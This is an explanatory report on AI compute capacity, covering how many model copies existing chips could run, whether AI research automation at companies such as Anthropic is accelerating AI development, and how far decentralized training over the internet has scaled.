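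A developer that moved most of its machines to running copies of a model would have to give up experiments and sales to customers who also need the chips. Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for only a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development, so a cluster that has just finished a training run usually has experiments waiting for it. The developer would make the switch only if it expected the copies' work to be worth more than the experiments and sales it would lose.

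### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had counted more than 15 million. No single developer has most of the world's stock, and OpenAI's share was about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

Memory bandwidth is often the better measure for running models. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million TB per second (90% interval 68 to 75 million), equal to that of 21 million H100s, and that the total has grown 4.1-fold a year. The figure includes some chips that are not yet installed or have already worn out.

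Capacity for agents has recently grown even faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The capacity figure comes from the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. By this index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do as much of this work as eight H200s, the improved version of the H100. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives further details about the index.

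That jump is unlikely to repeat soon. According to the same report, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to handle about 2.2 times as much agent work per chip as the GB300.

### Comparing the estimates

Published estimates range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies, mainly because they measure different things. One of the highest came in 2022 from Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would follow, for example, if training took 10^30 FLOP and each copy needed 10^14 FLOP per second. The cluster in the example above could run only 3 million copies at that rate, rather than about 300 million, because it would need about a century to perform 10^30 operations. Karnofsky's estimate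 assumes a much larger training run and leaves out memory limits.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. This is far fewer than Karnofsky's figure, but each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, and together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency and chips designed for inference.

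Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. It based this estimate partly on the number of chips OpenAI used for inference, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and partly on the number of messages ChatGPT sent.

These figures are easier to compare as numbers of copies that each write 50 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of a word.

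| Estimate | Tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| The example: 300,000 H100s, 128,000 tokens of text per copy | 50 million | 1 million |
| Epoch AI: OpenAI in autumn 2025 | 220 million | 4.4 million |
| AI 2027: 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | 670 million | 13 million |
| Epoch AI: Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 500 million to 20 billion | 10 million to 400 million |

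The last row assumes that all those chips, about 40% of the world's computing power at the time, run Kimi K2.6. The low end of its range assumes prompts of 128,000 tokens, and the high end assumes prompts of 8,000. The low end is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas a working agent can reuse most of its cache.

A later Epoch AI report, published in October 2026, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Extending the low end of the table's last row by two years, at 3.4-fold growth a year, gives about 116 million, which is within that range.

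Anthropic reported a much smaller figure in September 2026, roughly 30,000 agents running simultaneously. This is a count of agents in operation, while all the others estimate what some amount of hardware could support. At 50 tokens a second each, 30,000 agents would produce 1.5 million tokens a second. With a model like Kimi K2.6, that would take about 4 of the racks described earlier for short prompts, or about 145 for prompts of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's own models may well need more, but even several times as many racks would be a small part of the tens of thousands Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Hardware alone is therefore unlikely to be limiting the number to 30,000. A company also needs enough useful work for agents and some way to check the results.

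### What one copy is worth in human work

A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces 4.3 million tokens a day. The number of people who could do the same work depends on how many tokens are assumed to equal a given amount of human work, and Epoch AI tried two such assumptions.

The first rate is based on how fast people think. A person who thinks at about 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the copy would match 18 people. The second is based on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, matching one person's eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the copy would match between half a person and five people.

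Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of 7 million human workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, often estimated at 10^15 FLOP per second. That gives only about 100,000 workers from the same chips. These two reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 70, and neither accounts for the quality of the work.

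These conversions apply only to tasks the model can already do. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many tasks that current models fail at however much computing they use. Running 7 million copies of a model would not change that. Copies also spend time idle. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) separates agents that could work a 40-hour week on their own from ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, which spend most of their time waiting for the next instruction. Counting each open conversation as a worker would therefore overstate how much work is being done.

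The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. Over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

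The agents did far better overall, but they put in about ten times as many hours, if the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week. The researchers made more progress per hour, though early progress on a problem is often the easiest. At about $22 an hour, the agents were cheap enough that their slower progress didn't matter much. They could also check their work against a score, which much research lacks. The speedup from extra copies across a whole research programme depends on how well someone can divide the work among them and combine the results.

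## Would many more copies speed up AI development?

Copies of a capable model can do AI research, as the nine agents in Anthropic's experiment did. If their work improves the software, a developer can run more copies on the same chips or train more capable ones, and those copies can make further improvements. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the copies may run short of other resources, such as chips for experiments.

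By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at one leading company, Anthropic. It is much less clear whether that speed-up will keep leading to further ones, or whether spreading copies across many owners adds much.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach the same ability. By one measure, the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let R stand for research effort. Economists often describe progress with a formula like this one, leaving out a constant:

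growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about four times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

As long as people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If copies of a model take over the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many copies. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

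Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The second takes 10.4 months and the third takes 9.1. In theory A would become infinite in under eight years, though real software would reach some physical limit first. If β is 0.8 instead, the second doubling takes 13.8 months and the tenth takes 42. The copies still do useful research, but progress slows unless the developer adds chips.

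*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a fuller version of this model. It cites earlier work that found that λ might exceed β, though the evidence was mixed.

The model treats every copy as a complete replacement for a researcher, which today's copies are not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software, which lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, an unlimited number of copies could make the whole project at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into it because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

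### When experiments are the limit

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it describes how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If research labour is L, computing for experiments is K and both have equal weight, research input is

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

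When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Ten times the labour with the same computing then gives √10, or about 3.2, times the research input. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). Ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the input, and no amount of labour can give more than twice the input. The table also includes the two values of σ that Whitfill and Wu estimated, 2.58 and roughly zero.

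| σ | 2x labour | 10x labour | 100x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x | 35x | None |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The top three rows have similar values when labour only doubles. A company could therefore see solid gains from its first AI researchers even if adding many more would help little, so early success is weak evidence of how much a hundred times as many copies would speed up development.

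The table also assumes that the extra copies take no chips away from experiments. Suppose a company uses AI for all its research labour and gives 5% of its chips to the copies and 95% to experiments. If it raises the copies' share to 50%, it gets ten times the labour but only 53% of the experiments. With σ at 1, research input rises 2.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold. With σ at 0.5, it doesn't rise, and the company would do best to give the copies about 19% of the chips, for a 1.4-fold gain.

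Companies are already making this trade. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but growth that large means it was at most 1%.

There are ways around the limit. More efficient software increases the number of copies without taking chips from experiments. Copies might also choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that skill at learning from small experiments affects whether growth becomes explosive only if that skill keeps improving. Companies can also use the money that better AI earns to buy more chips, but making the chips and building the data centres takes time.

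### What past spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

In their baseline version, the input is raw computing power and σ is 2.58. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

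The two versions give different results because the price of a single operation fell while the largest models grew. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used more of them per researcher, which looks like substitution of computing power for researchers. But an experiment near the size of the largest model needed so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies still needed experiments even as they became more expensive.

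Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Whitfill and Wu do not settle this. They say the baseline has better data, but that adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct.

Both conclusions rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is the quantity the second version is supposed to study. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

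The baseline estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but their theory predicts different outcomes above and below 1. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the gains from more copies reach a ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they think is fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, growth becomes explosive only if half of λ exceeds β. The accelerating example above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, would not meet that condition.

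A low σ would therefore be strong evidence against an explosion, but would still allow a large one-off gain. A company that doubled its pace of research and got no faster after that would make in one year the progress it had expected to take two.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work.

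According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads had taken people 26% of their time and now took them none, they would do the rest about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other work. Claude may also lead some work that nobody would have done otherwise.

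According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace.

Companies often rely on their own staff to judge the speed-up, and people are bad at this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are no more reliable as a measure. The number that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but nobody thinks research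 went eight times as fast.

In November 2026 METR published a much more direct study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal information from Anthropic. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main result, that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. It also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

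Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. METR tracked progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to thezvi, the internal models made it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, though that was a reasonable reading of the public models alone.

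In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the result with the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI research, rather than more chips, plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks it already has.

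That depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. If AI caused just over half of a doubling in speed, then AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast, and extra chips or other inputs accounted for the rest. The full interval runs from 1.3 to 3, so the result could also fall well short of the threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in choosing between the rows of the table. The study is still better evidence than Anthropic's surveys or index, because outside researchers set out to measure the pace itself.

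### Does the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if outside inputs, such as people and chips, stop growing. In September 2026 they tried to calculate whether AI research had reached that point.

They assumed that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop sustains itself only if that gain is enough to double research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point.

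Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers had become four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the top of METR's survey range, the gain was about 4% per point.

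Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in its essay, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return was about 19% a point, above even the original threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began giving so much computing to coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and say the return has been rising.

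Their result is compatible with METR's later one. A return of 9% against a threshold of 15% means that each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total levels off at 2.5 times the original gain. A loop of that strength could double the pace of research while the numbers of people and chips keep increasing, but research could not keep accelerating without that growth. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result makes that harder to dismiss, but the extrapolation holds only if the loop is stronger than this calculation suggests.

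AI might also speed up one part of research and then stall. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially in work where a computer can check the answer with little compute. Models could get much better at improving code and solving mathematical problems without improving as much at work that is harder to measure.

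### What wider distribution adds

Nearly all this evidence concerns copies inside a company with enormous clusters. Cheaper hardware and open-weight models also let universities, small companies and hobbyists run copies. Together these groups can try more ideas, and when they publish their results, others don't have to repeat the work. Copies spread across groups with different interests may also duplicate less work than the same number of copies following one research plan, which would raise λ.

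Their main disadvantage is that they lack computing power for experiments. A group that rents eight data-centre chips all year at $2 an hour each pays about $140,000. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly what 36,000 such groups would spend in a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A single gaming card can't run an experiment while it is running a copy of the model.

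*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives some reason to think that 36,000 small groups could do part of the research that one large company does. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments of various sizes, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

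Much of that work is easy to divide, because a thousand experiments that each need one chip run just as well in a thousand places as in one building. An experiment that needs a thousand closely linked chips runs worse when those chips are spread out, and the spending figures don't show how much went on experiments of that kind. A trial run at a tenth of the final model's size, for example, counts as an experiment but is far beyond what a small group could run.

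Large experiments seem to matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who estimated that better methods improved the efficiency of pre-training by 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of frontier models. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8 times at small scale and almost 100 times at frontier scale. Small groups would undervalue many of the best methods, because the benefit hardly shows in the experiments they can run. They would also find methods that work in small models but fail in large ones, and only someone with a large cluster could identify them.

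Large companies have an advantage in using ideas that outsiders discover, because they can read published papers and test the promising ideas at full scale. They publish less about their own work. UNU reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and the size of datasets for some of their largest systems. Independent groups probably spend part of their limited computing on experiments that a company has already run and kept secret.

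Small groups are better placed to make existing models more efficient. Someone with one gaming card can find out in an afternoon whether a new form of quantization saves memory and how much it reduces quality. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of easily checked work, including speeding up inference and getting more out of finished models. Some of these gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. But as soon as the inventor of an improvement publishes it, anyone with a suitable machine can use it, including other small groups.

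Wider distribution is likely to speed up work on shrinking models more than work on developing stronger ones. For frontier research, the same chips are more useful in one cluster than scattered, because their owner can use them for many small experiments or one large one. The size of this advantage depends on how well scattered machines can work together on a single training run.

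## Can one large model be trained or run on machines scattered across the internet?

Several groups have trained a single model across machines connected only by the internet. The largest model they have finished used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the biggest models of 2025. People have also run large models this way, but each user waits much longer for an answer than with a data centre. Slow links between the machines are the main obstacle to both training and running them.

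When many machines train a model together, each one usually holds a full copy and works on different text. After each batch, every machine has a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. The machines average their gradients so that all the copies make the same change. This takes less than a second in a data centre, but much longer over a typical home connection, which uploads at only about 60 Mbps.

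Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a 671B-parameter model, similar to DeepSeek-V3, over such links. At 32 bits per number, one gradient is 2.7 TB. Each machine has to transfer about that much in each direction, which takes eight days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens, 63 million at a time, requires about 235,000 of these exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

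### Sending less data

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains on its own for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. They found that machines could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging updates that rarely would by itself cut the 5,000 years to ten.

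Developers can also make each exchange much smaller by quantizing the updates as well as the weights, and by using sparsification, which sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used both. The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine recorded what it left out and added it to later updates, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

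The machines in that run trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so the total saving was about 4,400-fold. The same saving would cut Epoch AI's 5,000-year figure to about 14 months.

The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10B-parameter model from Prime Intellect, worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then stopped for seven or eight minutes to exchange updates. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time, so the machines can keep training while they communicate. According to Epoch AI, combining it with 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100 compared with the naive approach.

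### Splitting the model between machines

All of these methods require every participant to train the whole model, so memory limits who can take part, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. The alternative is to divide the model's layers among the machines. Each machine runs a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. After the text has gone through the whole model, the machines pass gradients back in reverse order.

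Activations are large too. In the 8.6B-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained in 2026, a 4,096-token text produces 671 million bits at each handover, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pluralis made the activations about 100 times smaller. The company designed the model so that every layer builds its output from the same small set of patterns. So a machine sends only the amount of each pattern, and the next machine can rebuild the full activations exactly.

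The method relies on a model designed for it. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, describes a way to train a finished model further by compressing both the activations and the updates. This made training over links of about 200 Mbps more than 40 times as fast, with no loss of quality in the paper's tests.

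Splitting a model across machines works better as the model grows. Doubling the width of its layers doubles the size of the activations but roughly quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing.

Home machines also drop out without warning. Pluralis therefore gives each section of the model to several machines, which average a small random share of their weights from time to time. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that in an earlier run with a 7.5B model, these exchanges of weights failed so often that some machines averaged with only 10% of their partners. Pluralis chose to tolerate the resulting differences between copies rather than repeat each failed exchange.

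### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after the main stage of training, is easier to spread across machines with slow connections. Many machines run the model to produce attempts at a problem, a program scores the attempts, and a smaller group of machines uses the scores to adjust the weights.

An attempt of 20,000 tokens is only about 80 KB of text to upload. The machines also have to download the new weights, which takes about 43 minutes for a 32B model at 16 bits over a 200 Mbps connection. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating attempts during the download, using weights that are a few updates old, often two to five.

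Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32B model. More than 800 machines produced attempts, and together they used four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the weights. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports a much smaller experiment in which home computers produced the attempts. The model's first-try success rate on unseen problems rose from 29% to 63%.

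This kind of training needs a capable model to start from, so it helps people improve an open-weight model more than build one. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a product that the company made by training a published 36B model further over its own network of data centres.

### The cost in quality

A model learns less from the same amount of computing when the machines training it exchange updates less often. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in machines has the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about 6 times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

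That extrapolates a long way from a result on eight machines, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that returns already diminish beyond a couple of dozen machines. His company, Macrocosmos, splits models by layer, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of the other approach.

The main drawback of splitting a model by layer is slower training. Pluralis's 8.6B model learned almost as well as a version trained in one place, but the network processed only 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s with the same computing power would have.

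### What the runs have produced

The FLOP totals below follow the usual rule of thumb, six operations for each parameter and each training token.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10B | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40B | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72B | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6B | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
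| Orion-100B (2026) | 100B | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13B | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of these models. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, the latter on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, K2 65.5% and Llama 2 65.6%. Covenant-72B scored about four points lower than Llama 2 on two tests of common sense. After further training for chat, it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2's chat version solved 79%.

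Earlier decentralized models did far worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes Covenant-72B in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Each participant in training Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. About 17 participants contributed at any one time. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says that anonymous participants trained the model "on home internet connections", which gives the wrong idea of the hardware.

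The reported link speeds are also doubtful. Lidin and colleagues state that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, with uploads limited to 110 Mbps and downloads to 500 Mbps. But at those speeds, uploading a compressed update for 72 billion parameters, which is about 2 GB, would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten. The chips would then have been idle for more than a third of the time, compared with the reported 5% or so. The times fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

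Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's computers. Over 40 days, contributors connected 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. But a copy of the run's public dashboard from May 2026 shows that Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power at that moment. The whole network then had about as much computing power as 28 H100s, so volunteers supplied the equivalent of two or three H100s.

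### The larger runs of 2026

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but is far from finished. Macrocosmos trained it for about two days on 48 older Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centres, then stopped because of the cost. At that speed, training it on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would have taken almost five years. The run tested whether the software could handle a model of that size, and it did. Pluralis-13B, which Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates to September 2026, was also a test of new software.

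The most ambitious plan was for a trillion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Covenant-72B ran on the same network. In April 2026 the founder of the company behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor, and other participants used the public code to restart the part of the network that had run the model. According to BlockEden.xyz, they planned to start the trillion-parameter run in May.

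No results from that run seem to have appeared by October 2026. The renamed project has released a 10B model that came out of a competition, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. TAO Daily describes a competition in which participants submit models and whoever has the one that predicts text best collects all the rewards. Those rules don't require scattered machines to work together, so a competitor could train an entry in a single data centre. Covenant-72B therefore remains the largest finished run on record by total computing.

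### Could decentralized training catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralized training grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest training runs overall grew about fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but the difference was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, in 2031.

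Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough hardware for that, and uses two earlier projects to estimate how large they might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as was used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's participants own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

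Networks of these sizes could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as the largest decentralized runs so far. At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, runs would reach the lower figure in 16 months and the higher one in less than three years. Epoch AI says there is room for three to six more years of growth at that rate, but this is right only if the possible size of the networks also grows about fivefold a year, for instance because participants buy better chips.

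Epoch AI also seems to understate how much less computing power the networks have than leading data centres. It puts the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply a speed about ten times lower, as does Epoch AI's own statement that matching Folding@home would take a 30-fold expansion. The network was therefore probably closer to 3,000 times slower than the data centre.

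Runs in 2026 have not kept up with the trend either. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year after Covenant-72B's results came out in March, someone would have finished a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by October. One slow year doesn't prove the trend is over, especially since a single large run could restore it.

In principle, there are plenty of chips outside any single data centre, since the largest one at the end of 2025 held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. But as an earlier section described, demand for computing is growing faster than supply, so owners have good reasons to use their chips or rent them out instead of lending them to a shared project.

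Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at the scale of frontier models is technically possible but will not happen this decade. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, thinks it will probably never rival the largest centralized runs but could let a much wider group of people develop capable models. This seems right, because a group a few years behind the frontier can still produce a model that matters. Epoch AI notes that decentralized runs would fall outside any rules that rely on training happening in large data centres.

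### The case from the networks' developers

The companies that build these networks are more optimistic. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that networks will eventually gather far more computing power than any company and therefore train the best models. He has a financial interest in the outcome because he leads Pluralis, which had raised $7.6 million from investors when Fortune (2025) reported on it.

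Long's main evidence is that Bitcoin's participants used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Comparing electricity use makes a network's potential look much greater than Epoch AI's comparison of spending does, because AI hardware costs far more per watt than Bitcoin hardware. At $30 billion a gigawatt, a 17-gigawatt AI network would cost about $500 billion. Bitcoin's existing machines wouldn't help, because they don't do the kind of arithmetic that training requires.

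Long also says that scattered machines avoid the cost of cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses, and can use cheap local power. He accepts that they may still be less efficient, but thinks this matters little if they produce a model that is better than its rivals. That part of the argument depends on the networks becoming very large, which has not happened.

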